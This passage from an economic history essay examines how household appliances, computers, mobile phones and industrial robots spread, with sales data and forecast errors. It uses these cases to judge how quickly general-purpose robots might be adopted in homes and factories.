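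Many products also took off when their price, not adjusted for inflation, was near $1,000, $500 or $100. For a robot launched at $20,000, the average ratio implies takeoff at about $12,600, while these price points imply takeoff at $1,000 or less. Neither figure is a reliable guide for a robot that might do many jobs, because most products in the sample did only one.

The entry of new firms may matter more than price in determining when a product's sales take off. Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus argue in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002) that early sales are low because the first versions of a product are primitive. New firms then enter the market, the product improves, buyers come to think better of it, and sales take off, even if the price hasn't fallen. Among consumer and industrial products introduced in the United States over 150 years, the entry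 of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than anything else Agarwal and Bayus measured, including price cuts.

Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Rising sales lower the cost of making each unit, so a price may fall because a product is taking off. Golder and Tellis acknowledge this limitation. Firms also enter a market when they expect it to grow, so a rush of new makers may signal that takeoff is near rather than cause it.

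Colour television fits the quality account, since it did not take off until five years after RCA had halved the price. Washing machines support it too, although they show that a count of manufacturers is a poor measure of quality when most of them make the same machine. In 1924 the United States had about 100 washing-machine plants, which should have meant rapid improvement if the number of makers were what mattered. But syndicates run by Maytag held the main patents, and their licensees made 85% of the powered machines sold in 1922. A 1934 trade article criticised "the almost complete uniformity of present washer design". The two inventors of the automatic washing machine had to raise money outside the industry.

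### Rapid growth and the slump that follows

After takeoff, sales in the 30 categories that Golder and Tellis studied in 2004 grew by an average of 45% a year for eight years. At that rate, sales double in just under two years and grow almost twentyfold over the eight. Sales then fell by 15% and stayed below their earlier peak for five years. The fall typically came when 34% of households owned the product, about half the share that eventually owned it. Products with the biggest jumps in sales at takeoff tended to have the biggest falls later. Steeper price cuts and a growing economy made a fall less likely.

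Those averages describe the United States. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, looked for the same pattern in ten products across up to 19 countries. They counted a slump only if sales fell for at least two years and by at least 10% from their peak. Sales slumped in 148 of the 156 cases in which a product had taken off in a country. The results for kitchen and laundry appliances differed from those for entertainment and information products.

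| Average | Kitchen and laundry | Entertainment and information |
|---|---|---|
| Years from takeoff to slump | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Penetration when the slump began | 33% | 26% |
| Fall in sales in the first year | 10% | 17% |
| Years until sales passed the old peak, where they did | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Sales of kitchen and laundry appliances were more likely to start slumping when the economy was contracting. In Germany, for instance, dishwasher sales peaked in 1973 and fell in the recession of 1974. Recessions made no clear difference for entertainment and information products, whose sales seemed to slump after enthusiasts had bought them but before the wider public was persuaded. Slumps in both groups were also more likely in years with many important patents, perhaps because buyers were waiting for a better model.

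If household robots sell like kitchen appliances, a recession ten years into their growth could cut sales for most of the following decade, even if the market was not yet saturated. A Bass curve fitted during the slump would probably put the market's limit too low, as happened with colour television in 1958.

### The years before launch

Kohli and colleagues measured an earlier delay, called incubation, for 32 durables that succeeded in the United States. They counted from the last patent filed before launch to the year substantial sales records begin. Incubation averaged 8.3 years, with a median of seven. The electric carving knife took less than a year and the dishwasher took 23, while major appliances as a group averaged 9.2. Unlike the wait for takeoff, incubation did not get shorter for more recent products. Some of these products were sold in small numbers before the records start,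 so the two periods can overlap, and adding their averages would count some years twice.

Products with longer incubation periods tended to reach peak sales later, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.68. A good part of this comes from the dishwasher, which took 49 years to peak. Without it, Kohli and colleagues' published figures still give a substantial correlation of 0.54. They link the dishwasher's slow progress to inconvenient early designs, the need for special soap, and doubts about cleanliness and who in the family should do the dishes. More generally, they suspect that incubation is longest for products that require people to change their habits. A robot that moves around the home and handles the family's belongings would probably require such changes.

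Incubation time also improved forecasts. Kohli and colleagues used it, together with product type and launch year, to predict penetration one to three years ahead without any sales data, with an average error of 31.5%. A Bass model fitted to the first four to eight years of sales did slightly worse, at 34.3%. Combining the two methods cut the error to 26.1%. But a short incubation does not guarantee a large market. The carving knife and the trash compactor reached peak sales within three years of launch, and neither became a standard appliance.

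Whirlpool, the American appliance maker, used the takeoff model to help decide how to test and launch the Personal Valet. This was a cabinet, developed in the 1990s, that removed wrinkles and smells from up to three garments at a time. Whirlpool considered it the first new category of appliance in 30 years. It avoided several obstacles that had slowed the adoption of the washing machine, because it ran from a normal socket, needed no plumbing and could stand in a bedroom. It was meant to replace trips to the dry cleaner, but it could not remove visible stains, and about a quarter of the clothes people take to the dry cleaner have them. Owners would still have needed the dry cleaner for those clothes, much as owners of early washing machines still spent most of washday doing laundry.

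The Personal Valet never became a common household appliance. The takeoff model could not have helped Whirlpool much in predicting this, because Golder and Tellis had estimated the model from products that succeeded. It could help a manufacturer judge how long to wait for a takeoff if the product was eventually going to take off.

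## Personal computers and mobile phones

A general-purpose robot would have more in common technically with a computer or a phone than with a washing machine. Mobile phones spread very quickly, going from 10 subscriptions per 100 Americans to 50 in about eight years. Personal computers took about 15 years to go from a tenth of American homes to half, which is slower than people tend to remember and not much faster than the washing machine, which took 19.

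### Computers, phones and smartphones in the United States

The first popular ready-made home computers, among them the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Commercial cellular service began in late 1983. The U.S. Census Bureau first asked households about computers in 1984, and *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (Day, Janus and Davis, 2005) gives the results up to 2003. The phone subscriptions in the table come from FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the United States*. The household phone figures also come from the Census Bureau, as reported in beSpacific's *Homes With Cell Phones Nearly Double in First Half of Decade* and, for 2011, by the radio station KPEL 96.5.

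| Year | Households with a computer | Mobile subscriptions per 100 people | Households with a mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | 0.04 | |
| 1989 | 15% | 1.4 | |
| 1993 | 23% | 6.2 | |
| 1997 | 37% | 20 | |
| 1998 | 42% | 25 | 36% |
| 2000 | 51% | 39 | |
| 2003 | 62% | 55 | |
| 2005 | 67% | 69 | 71% |
| 2011 | 76% | 95 | 89% |

Linear interpolation between surveys gives estimates of a tenth of homes with a computer in about 1985 and half by the end of 1999. Mobile subscriptions passed 10 per 100 people in 1995 and 50 in 2003. Subscriptions are an imperfect count of owners, because some people have several and others share one. By 2024 the United States had 579 million wireless connections, or 1.7 per person, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular by the numbers*. Mobile phones reached half of homes around 2001, slightly later than computers, although they had started six years after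 computers.

Smartphones mostly replaced phones that people already had. In early 2010, less than three years after Apple released the iPhone, about 50 million of the 285 million US mobile subscriptions (18%) were for smartphones or similar handheld devices (McIntyre, 2010, *US Cellular Subcribers Hit 285 Million As Monthly Bills Fall*). By 2013, more than half of American adults had a smartphone. Total subscriptions rose only from 89 to 97 per 100 people between 2009 and 2013, so most new smartphone owners must have switched from an ordinary phone. The first household robots will have no earlier robots to replace.

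### Why computers took longer

A home computer of the early 1980s could play games, run simple programs and process text, but few families had enough typing or bookkeeping to justify buying one. Buyers were often people who already knew what a computer was for. NTIA's *Percent of U.S. Households with Computers* shows that in 1984, 16.4% of households headed by a college graduate had one, compared with 5.9% of those headed by someone who had finished only high school. In 1998, 7.9% of households headed by someone with only elementary schooling had one.

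The share of homes with a computer grew by about 13% a year from 1984 to 1989, 11% from 1989 to 1993, 13% from 1993 to 1997 and 12% from 1997 to 2000. On a Bass curve, growth would have slowed a good deal as ownership rose from 8% to 51%. Growth probably stayed steady because computers kept getting cheaper and more useful, so each year they attracted people who would not have wanted the previous year's model.

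The internet was only part of the reason households bought computers. In 1997 fewer than half of the homes with a computer had anyone using the internet, so most owners had bought for some other reason. Ownership had already been growing just as fast. By 2003, 88% of homes with a computer were online. Children were another reason to buy. In 2003 more than three quarters of households with a school-age child had a computer, compared with 57% of other households.

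By 2003, personal computers had been on the market for 26 years and most households owned one, but many people still saw no use for them. Day and colleagues report that 45% of households had no internet access that year, and that most of these had no computer either. When the Census Bureau asked the households without a computer why they were not online, 41% said the main reason was that they didn't need it or weren't interested. The bureau did not ask why they had no computer, but the reasons were probably similar.

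### What made phones fast

Cellular service met a demand that already existed. Before it, a few radio channels carried all mobile calls in each city, and customers in New York could wait many years for a connection, according to a National Academies Press volume. The first cellular customers paid $3,000 for a handset the size of a brick and more than $100 a month for service, according to RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008). Even so, the number of subscribers doubled in 1986.

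These customers could also call almost anyone from the first day, because mobile phones connected to a landline network that reached nearly every home. Unlike most new communication devices, the mobile phone was therefore useful before many other people had one. As more people carried mobiles, owners could reach each other away from home and send text messages, which made the phone more useful still. Operators had to build the radio part of the network, but they could do so city by city and pay for new sites with revenue from existing customers. CTIA (2009), the wireless industry's trade association, counted 346 cell sites in January 1985 and 104,288 in December 2000.

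Prices then fell for more than a decade. The average monthly bill went from $98 in December 1988 to $39 in December 1998, then rose a little because people talked for longer. Operators' revenue per minute still fell, from 44 cents in 1993 to 11 cents in 2002, according to the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator. Prices fell partly because competition increased. Each area originally had two operators, but the FCC auctioned more radio spectrum in the mid-1990s, and by the end of 2000 three quarters of Americans lived in counties with five or more.

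According to CTIA's counts, annual growth in mobile phone subscribers slowed from 100% in 1986 to 26% in 1997, roughly as a Bass curve would predict. The price of a minute then halved over the next three years, which helped keep growth between 24% and 27%.

Operators also commonly sold phones below cost, or gave them away, to customers who signed a contract. At the average monthly bill of about $45 in late 2000, a two-year contract brought in about $1,090, so an operator could give away a $200 phone and recover its cost from less than a fifth of the customer's payments. The contracts encouraged people to replace their phones every couple of years, which gave manufacturers large, steady sales and allowed better designs to reach most users within a few years.

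### Poorer countries

Mobile phone use grew faster outside the richest countries almost from the beginning. From 1991 to 1994, subscriptions rose by 46% a year in the United States, Canada and Western Europe and by 65% a year in the rest of the world, according to Technology Futures, a forecasting firm. The rest of the world started from a much smaller base, and it included Japan as well as poor countries. Payment rules also affected growth. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, credits a "huge upswing" in Mexican mobile use to a rule that made callers, not recipients, pay for calls.

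*Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) provides the best comparison across countries, using 848 adoption histories from 1977 to 2010, each following one of 15 consumer durables in one of 86 countries. Sood and Van den Bulte fitted a Bass model to each history and checked whether the estimated ceiling on adoption ruled out the product ever reaching half of households. It did for only four of 74 mobile phone histories, even though most of those came from middle-income countries, compared with 19 of 56 personal computer histories and 42 of 47 dishwasher histories.

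The dishwasher result is probably too pessimistic, because Van den Bulte's earlier work with Lilien found that estimated ceilings on adoption tend to be just above the latest data. Even so, the gap between phones and dishwashers is too large to dismiss. A phone was useful even in a home without piped water or a landline.

### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

In the early 1980s AT&T, which had developed cellular technology and ran most of the American telephone system, had a forecast that the United States would have about 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000. The actual number at the end of 2000 was 109.5 million, about 39% of the population, according to the FCC. Subscriptions passed 900,000 in the second half of 1987, 13 years earlier than forecast.

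People usually attribute the forecast of 900,000 to the consulting firm McKinsey. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, for example, says McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the technology was not worth pursuing. Two other accounts do not name McKinsey. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993) credits the figure to "a consultant's study," and *McCaw/AT&T History*, from Rutgers University's WINLAB laboratory, traces it to a document AT&T filed with the FCC. Both could be right if AT&T filed a consultant's numbers. The figure is therefore probably genuine, but McKinsey's authorship is unconfirmed.

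The forecast may not have been why AT&T gave up cellular when it broke up in 1984. Gregson's *Breaking Ma Bell* calls the episode an industry urban legend with several competing explanations. One of AT&T's lawyers recalled that "no one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff". Others believed that AT&T wanted to keep the business but expected the government to forbid it. A government lawyer remembered that the settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and then announced that the regional telephone companies would get cellular.

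Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, came across the same forecast in 1981 and decided to enter the business. Licences then cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area they covered. The forecast was more than 100 times too low, but it was still high enough to justify buying at that price. According to WINLAB's history, McCaw used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend against the licences. By 1989 his company was paying $350 a person.

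Other forecasters also underestimated mobile phone adoption. In early 1984 Donald Porter, a marketing director at the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted just over two million American subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time. Motorola's 1980 projection for 2000 was 207,399 phones, according to Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*, but it covered only ten cities and may refer to annual sales. In 1991 or 1992, Motorola forecast 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000, according to forecasts collected by the ITU. In 2000 experts expected more than 600 million by the end of that year, according to the Clinton White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*.

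| Forecast made | What it predicted | Predicted | Actual | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | US subscribers, 2000 | 0.9 million | 109.5 million | 122 |
| 1984 | US subscribers, 2000 | just over 2 million | 109.5 million | about 50 |
| 1991–92 | World subscribers, 2000 | 100 million | over 600 million | over 6 |
| 1993 | US subscribers, 1997 | 36 million | 57 million | 1.6 |

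The errors shrank as the forecasts covered fewer years and drew on more sales data. Much of their size came from compounding. To reach Porter's forecast of two million subscribers from the 91,600 of January 1985, the number had to grow 21% a year for 16 years, already a substantial rate. It actually grew by an average of 56% a year.

The forecasters also had the wrong product in mind. In 1980 the industry expected most cellular phones to be car phones. As late as 1995 the FCC described cellular service as a business tool that operators had only recently begun to sell to the mass market. The forecasts may have been reasonable for expensive car phones, but the potential market grew when phones became cheap and small enough for a pocket. A forecaster who estimates the market for household robots from the number of families that employ a cleaner could make the same mistake. RCA's forecast for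 colour television was too high by a factor of about 40, however, so the phone example does not show that forecasts of new products are usually too low.

### Whether adoption has sped up

New products have not consistently spread faster than older ones, although charts of American technology adoption often give that impression. Colour television went from a tenth of homes to half in about six years in the 1960s, faster than the mobile phone in the 1990s and more than twice as fast as the computer. Some earlier studies found that adoption had accelerated in the United States, including a rise in q for electronics, but a study of four products in 31 countries found no general acceleration.

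Adoption speed is hard to measure partly because researchers must decide which year to count from. Three earlier studies gave dates for when microwave ovens went on sale in America that differed by up to 11 years. Many others used the first year with data as the launch date, which makes adoption look faster than it was. Sood and Van den Bulte avoided this problem by counting from the year each product reached 1% of a country's households. They then estimated the chance that a product still below 10%, or below 50%, would cross that level in a given year.

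These chances rose between 1977 and 2010, especially after 2000. But the products in the data were also getting older, and a product that has been spreading for several years is more likely to cross a threshold than one that has just started. Once Sood and Van den Bulte allowed for the products' age, the speed-up to 10% disappeared. The speed-up to 50% remained in rich countries, but in poorer ones it depended on the statistical model.

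Comparing products that started early with those that started late is more relevant to robots. When Sood and Van den Bulte grouped the products by the year each reached 1%, their full data showed no convincing speed-up to 10% among later products and only a weak one to 50%. The sample also favours fast products. Only four of the 15 (air conditioners, dishwashers, microwaves and tumble driers) are household appliances, and most of the rest are electronics. A forecaster therefore has some reason to expect a robot to move from 10% to 50% of homes faster than a similar product would have in 1980, but little reason to expect it to reach the first 10% sooner.

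The same data show no sign that poor countries are catching up. The gap between rich and poor countries in the time products took to reach 10% of households stayed about the same, and the gap in the time to reach 50% widened. No product in the data went from 1% to 50% of households in India. Income growth was associated with faster adoption of electronics, though not in every version of the analysis. It made no clear difference for household appliances. If families treat robots as appliances, rising incomes in middle-income countries may increase sales less than manufacturers hope.

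### Which of the phone's advantages a robot would share

A household robot could use the electricity and internet connections that most homes in rich countries already have, so its makers would not need to build anything like 100,000 cell sites. But the first mobile handset was also useful because it could call landlines, whereas a robot has to be useful through its own skills, which makes it more like the computer of 1984.

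A general-purpose robot's usefulness would depend less than a phone's on how many other people own one. A robot can fold laundry equally well whether or not the neighbours have one. Owners could still benefit indirectly if manufacturers used data from robots in homes to improve the software for all of them. These improvements could also reach existing robots, so one bought for one or two chores could become useful for ten. That might keep adoption growing steadily for a long time, as better software and the internet probably did for computers.

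Phone subsidies would be much harder to copy for robots. Recovering the cost of a $200 handset over two years took about $8 a month out of a $45 bill. For a $20,000 robot, it would take $833 a month, before interest, repairs and any profit. Over five years this falls to $333 a month, but the robot would have to last that long and stay good enough that the customer keeps paying. Few households would replace a $20,000 machine every two years, so a better design would take longer to reach most owners than a better phone did.

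## Industrial robots from 1961 to today

Firms have been buying robots for more than sixty years, which makes the industrial robot the closest precedent for general-purpose robots at work. Unimation, a company founded by Joseph Engelberger, installed the first one, the Unimate, in a General Motors factory in 1961. By the end of 2025, factories around the world were using about five million industrial robots. Growth has been fast in some countries and decades, but much slower in the United States than almost everyone there expected in the early 1980s.

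### The number in use

Early robot counts depend heavily on the definition of a robot. Japan's robot association counted about 77,000 in Japan at the end of 1980, including hand-operated manipulators and machines that could repeat only one fixed sequence. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, left these out to match the international definition, which requires a machine that users can reprogram. That reduced the Japanese figure to 14,250.

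| End of year, except 1991 | Japan | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,000 | 1,200 | |
| 1980 | 14,250 | 3,400 | |
| 1985 | 93,000 | 20,000 | |
| 1991 | 176,000 | 37,000 | |
| 1994 | about 370,000 | 53,000 | |
| 1999 | | | 743,000 |
| 2024 | 450,500 | | about 4.6 million |
| 2025 | | | 5 million |

The figures up to 1985 come from Tani, those for 1991 from a trade association, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), and those for 1994 from WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995). *World survey reports boom in robot investment* gives the 1999 total. It also puts cumulative sales at 1.1 million, so about a third of all the robots ever sold had gone out of use by then. Japan's stock for 2024 is from The Robot Report. The 1991 count for Japan was probably out of date or narrower than the 1994 one. Together they imply that Japan's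 stock doubled in three years, which could hardly have happened, because its factories installed only a little over 60,000 robots even in the peak year of 1990.

Japan's boom ended with the recession of the early 1990s. More than two thirds of the robots supplied there in 1997 replaced old ones, and in 1998 factories scrapped more than they installed, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. The Japanese stock in 2024 was only about a fifth larger than thirty years earlier. Japanese factories had not run out of technical uses for robots, even though this plateau looks like the top of an S-curve. South Korea now has 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, while Japan has 446, according to figures in I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication.

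Growth since then has come mostly from China. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The United States came second with almost 38,500, more than it had in use in 1991. China's stock is about two million, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It still has only 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with South Korea's 1,220 on the same count. Chinese demand is spread across several industries. Electronics firms took 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

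Between 1999 and 2025 the world stock of industrial robots grew by about 7.6% a year, doubling every nine and a half years. It has grown somewhat faster recently, more than doubling in seven years. The IFR expects annual installations to rise from over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. A single Bass curve would fit this history badly because growth has moved from one country to the next, each with its own boom and pause.

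### What Americans expected for 1990

In the early 1980s, Congress's Joint Economic Committee heard that the United States could have 100,000 to 150,000 robots in use by 1990. People who knew the industry well gave similar numbers.

| Forecaster | US robots in use, 1990 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | about 95,000 |
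| Robot Institute of America, trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Two labour economists, 1983 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Actual number in 1991 | 37,000 |

Popular forecasts went higher still. Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983) told readers to expect 100,000 to 200,000.

The two economists studying what robots would do to jobs in Michigan came closest. They treated 100,000 robots by 1990, which others thought likely, as a ceiling because American industry lacked engineers who understood robots, installations were expensive, and managers wanted their money back quickly. They also showed how much such forecasts depended on the assumed growth rate. Starting from their estimate of 6,800 robots at the end of 1982, growth of 30% a year gave 55,000 by 1990, and growth of 40% gave 100,000. The actual rate up to 1991 was about 22%, so even their lower figure was too high. The American stock did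 not pass 50,000 until about 1994.

The stock of robots grew by 42% a year from 1980 to 1985, but by only about 12% a year over the next five years. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 118,000 robots in 1990, within the range forecast to Congress. An analyst checking the forecasts in 1985 would therefore have had no reason to lower them, and might have raised the cautious one.

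Some of the plans relied on robots that did not yet work. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. About 5,000 of these would assemble parts, up from 17 in 1980. Assembly by robots was still mostly confined to laboratories and trials, because a robot might have to fit together 8 to 16 parts without a mistake for 14 hours a day.

Estimates of job losses extended further into the future. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981), a Carnegie-Mellon University report, examined the likely social and economic effects of robots. A year later, Ayres and Miller wrote that robots with simple senses could in theory replace three million of the eight million machine operators in American manufacturing, though this would take at least twenty years. They thought more sophisticated robots might conceivably replace nearly all of the operators by 2025. They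 based these estimates largely on a survey of firms that used robots, with 16 respondents. They asked which jobs a robot could do, but not whether an employer would find it worth paying for.

### The cost of everything except the robot

William Tanner and William Adolfson, who studied robots in car factories for the US Department of Transportation, itemised the costs of a typical installation in 1982. The single robot, which loaded a machine tool, cost $55,000, but the whole installation cost $125,000.

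| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Robot | $55,000 |
| Conveyors and devices that line up the parts | $15,000 |
| System design | $10,000 |
| Lost production during start-up | $10,000 |
| Controls and connections to other machines | $7,000 |
| Gripper or other tool on the arm | $5,000 |
| Guard rails and other safety devices | $5,000 |
| Preparing the site | $5,000 |
| Moving and altering existing equipment | $5,000 |
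| Installation, programming and debugging | $5,000 |
| Staff training | $3,000 |

In a welding line with 12 robots, the robots made up 34% of the $2.5 million cost. Robots also made up less than half the cost in the Japanese survey data that Tani (1987) used in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, where a complete system cost 2.07 times as much as the robot.

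This limits how much a fall in robot prices can raise sales. Halving the price of the robot in the table would cut the cost of the installation by 22%. An average robot in 1999 cost a fifth as much as its 1990 equivalent, according to *The robotics industry world-wide* (2002). A fall that large would cut the cost of the installation by 35%, from $125,000 to $81,000, if nothing else became cheaper.

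American firms usually wanted a robot to repay its cost within two or three years. The average American manufacturing wage in 1984 was $9.19 an hour, or about $18,400 for a 2,000-hour year. If the $125,000 installation replaced one worker per shift, it would pay for itself in 6.8 years with one shift, 3.4 years with two and 2.3 years with three. These figures leave out fringe benefits, which would shorten the payback, and maintenance, which would lengthen it. Roughly speaking, a robot made financial sense only in a factory that ran day and night or paid unusually well. Car factories often did both, but small workshops rarely did. Engelberger also advised against using fewer than three robots at one site, because so few would not justify the cost of maintenance.

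Many of the systems that firms did buy disappointed them. Users told the Michigan economists to expect a longer start-up than planned, which was costly when the aim was to save labour. *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a study by the Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA), found that early American robots were often too complicated and that buyers expected unrealistic gains in productivity. Major customers then turned to foreign suppliers. The machines themselves could be very durable, as the pioneer Unimate showed by running for 100,000 hours at General Motors. Getting a robot, its tools and the surrounding machines to work together on a new job was harder, and few people knew how. When one company advertised for a graduate engineer with robotics experience, only one applicant had any.

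### Car makers stop buying

Car makers bought so many of the early American robots that the robot makers' survival could depend on one industry's budget. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, was the largest seller in the United States. It lost $90 million in orders when car makers ran short of cash, and its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. At the time, only 10% to 15% of its business came from outside the car industry. By 1991, it had raised that share to 40%, and its sales had more than doubled since 1987.

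Other companies did not recover. BXA found that shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to less than $150.6 million. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and large firms including Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron left. By 1989 the remaining factories were using 54% of their capacity.

Demand for robots held up better than the American makers did. Imports rose from $88.4 million in 1984 to $181.4 million in 1989. Adding American shipments brings the totals to about $314 million and $332 million, so the market was roughly flat. These totals are approximate because some of the American output was exported. A flat market was still a disaster for companies that had planned for growth of 35% or more a year. This stall resembles the slumps that followed takeoff in household products, but it came much earlier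 in the product's spread. American factories had only about one robot for every thousand workers in 1985.

### Japan's head start

Explanations for Japan's lead often begin with wages. BXA argued that the United States had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots, whereas Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of labour. The shortage is easier to document than the difference in pay. In Tani's comparison of eight countries, American manufacturing wages in 1984 were the highest, at $9.19 an hour against $6.82 in Japan, yet Japan had seven times as many robots per worker. Among the other seven countries, those with higher wages tended to have more robots, and wages accounted for 81% of the variation. Adding the United States cut this to 19%. Tani noted that the dollar was unusually strong in 1984, and that the United States would have come close to fitting the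 pattern at the 1987 exchange rate.

An employer who can't find workers will compare the price of a robot with the value of lost production, which may be far more than a wage. This would help explain why Japanese firms bought so many robots. *Robots and use in Japanese Industry* (Kahaner, 1991), a report from the US Office of Naval Research's Asian office, attributed a 19% rise in Japanese robot production in 1990 to a labour shortage, strong investment and government policy.

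Japanese firms also seem to have been better at turning robot technology into products. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, found that Japanese firms developed innovations more quickly and cheaply than American firms only when they built on technology from outside the firm. They spent relatively more than American firms on tooling and manufacturing facilities, and relatively less on preparing to market the product. In robotics, their advantage seemed to grow as work moved from research towards the market. The Japanese robot industry had begun with outside technology, when Kawasaki started to build Unimates under licence in the late 1960s.

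Mansfield (1990), in *Robots and the Imitation Process*, also used a model of how innovations spread from firm to firm to study robots in both countries. Mansfield had proposed the model in 1961, and researchers had since applied it to dozens of innovations, from diesel locomotives to computer-controlled machine tools. It resembles the imitation part of the Bass model, except that imitation is stronger when an innovation is more profitable and weaker when it requires a larger investment. An American robot installation with a payback of several years was therefore unlikely to spread quickly, because its profitability was low and the investment was large.

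Until 1985, Japan led more because it started early than because its robot use grew faster. Tani fitted the same growth curve to six countries, with a different delay for each. On that curve, robots per worker grew by 47% a year, and the United States was 4.3 years behind Japan, West Germany 4.9 and Britain 7.5. Tani suggested using the leading country's history to predict the others. By that method, the United States should have reached Japan's 1985 density in about 1989, with about 145,000 robots.

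The United States had 37,000 robots two years later. If manufacturing employment had stayed at its 1985 level, American factories in 1991 would have had about as many robots per worker as Japan had in 1981, so the American lag had grown from about four years to ten. The forecast based on Japan was almost four times too high, even though Japan was a very good analogue, with the same machines in the same kinds of factory and a decade of data that matched well.

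### Japan's own forecasts

At IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, Tani also compared several forecasts for Japan. They covered what Japanese statistics called advanced robots, meaning robots that could repeat movements a worker had taught them, follow a numerical program, or sense and respond to their surroundings.

| Method | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic model, wages rising 2% a year | 154,000 | 365,000 |
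| Economic model, wages rising 4% a year | 282,000 | 1,184,000 |
| Economic model, wages constant | 86,000 | 118,000 |
| Alternative economic model | 104,000 | 155,000 |
| Robot association's survey of users | 162,000 | 327,000 |
| S-curve fitted to past numbers | below 142,000 | below 142,000 |

Tani's main model assumes that manufacturers choose the cheapest mix of workers and robots, so the number of robots per worker depends on the cost of a robot relative to a year's wages. In the data for 1980 to 1985, a 10% fall in this relative cost went with a rise of about 45% in robots per worker. The price of robots fell by 9.6% each time cumulative production doubled. Higher wages therefore lead firms to buy more robots, which lowers the price and leads firms to buy still more. Because of this feedback, raising assumed wage growth from zero to 4% a year multiplies the 1995 forecast by ten. Tani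 considered the model too sensitive to wages and built the alternative version to reduce the problem.

The main model and the survey of users came closest to the later trade counts of 176,000 robots in 1991 and about 370,000 at the end of 1994. The comparison is rough because the counts may use a wider definition. The model also needed the right wage forecast, and the change meant to improve it made it less accurate. The S-curve did worst, although it had explained 99.9% of the variation in the past data. Its ceiling was less than half the number Japan recorded a few years later, another case of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien found. The users were asked about their own needs and had information that was not in the sales record.

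### Few factories own one

The share of factories with any robots is much lower than one might expect from the total of five million machines. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, used a Census Bureau survey that first included questions about robots in 2018. Of the American plants surveyed, 9.8% had robots that year and 11.1% had them in 2019. Industrial robots took almost 60 years to reach a tenth of these plants, longer than dishwashers took to reach a tenth of homes.

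The true share is probably lower, because almost two thirds of American manufacturing plants are too small to receive the survey form. If none of those had a robot, the share for all plants in 2019 would have been about 4%. Plants with robots tend to be large, and they employed 25.7% of manufacturing workers in 2019. In 2018, they employed 39.3% of workers in transport equipment but only 3.8% in leather goods.

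European figures are similar. In 2018, 7% of EU firms with at least ten employees used an industrial or service robot, according to official statistics reported by Daily Sabah (2019). The share was 25% among firms with 250 or more employees, 12% among medium-sized firms and 5% among those with 10 to 49. Spain had the highest national share, at 11%.

Robots also cluster geographically, even after allowing for the industries in each area. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call places with unusually many robots "robot hubs". An area with at least one integrator, a firm that specialises in installing robots for others, was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a hub. Integrators may attract robot users or may open where users already are, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. A plant was also more likely to have robots if others in its area and industry did. This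 could be because plants imitate each other, as in the Bass model, or because they draw on the same supply of technicians and advice.

Robot hubs also had higher union membership, which fits poorly with BXA's claim that American unions' bias against automation had held robots back. The United Auto Workers told reporters in 1991 that its members often installed robots. Much of the clustering remains what Erik Brynjolfsson calls "unexplained dark matter" in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

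### What a general-purpose robot would change

A robot that could stand at an existing workbench, pick parts out of an ordinary bin and learn a new job from a demonstration would remove much of the integration cost. In the 1982 installation, it might have eliminated the need for system design, conveyors, a special gripper, controls, site preparation and changes to other equipment, which together made up $47,000 of the $125,000 cost. If the new robot cost as much as the old one, the installation would cost $78,000. If it also worked as fast as a person and replaced one worker on each of two shifts, it would pay for itself in 2.1 years instead of 3.4. At half that speed, it would take 4.2 years, longer than the fixed robot.

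The IFR says that ordinary robot arms are also becoming easier to program and integrate, which is already lowering the cost of deployment and bringing in new kinds of customers. A general-purpose robot will have to compete with these arms as well as with workers, and an arm bolted to the floor is likely to be faster at a job that repeats all day.

Small firms could gain the most from general-purpose robots. A workshop that makes fifty of one part and then thirty of another can't keep a conventional robot busy, because each change of product may need new tools and programming. A robot that moved between jobs during the day could work enough hours to pay for itself. It would still need someone to maintain it and correct its mistakes, and a firm with twenty employees may have nobody to spare. Makers could offer remote support or rent robots by the hour, which would shift the cost and the risk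 to them.

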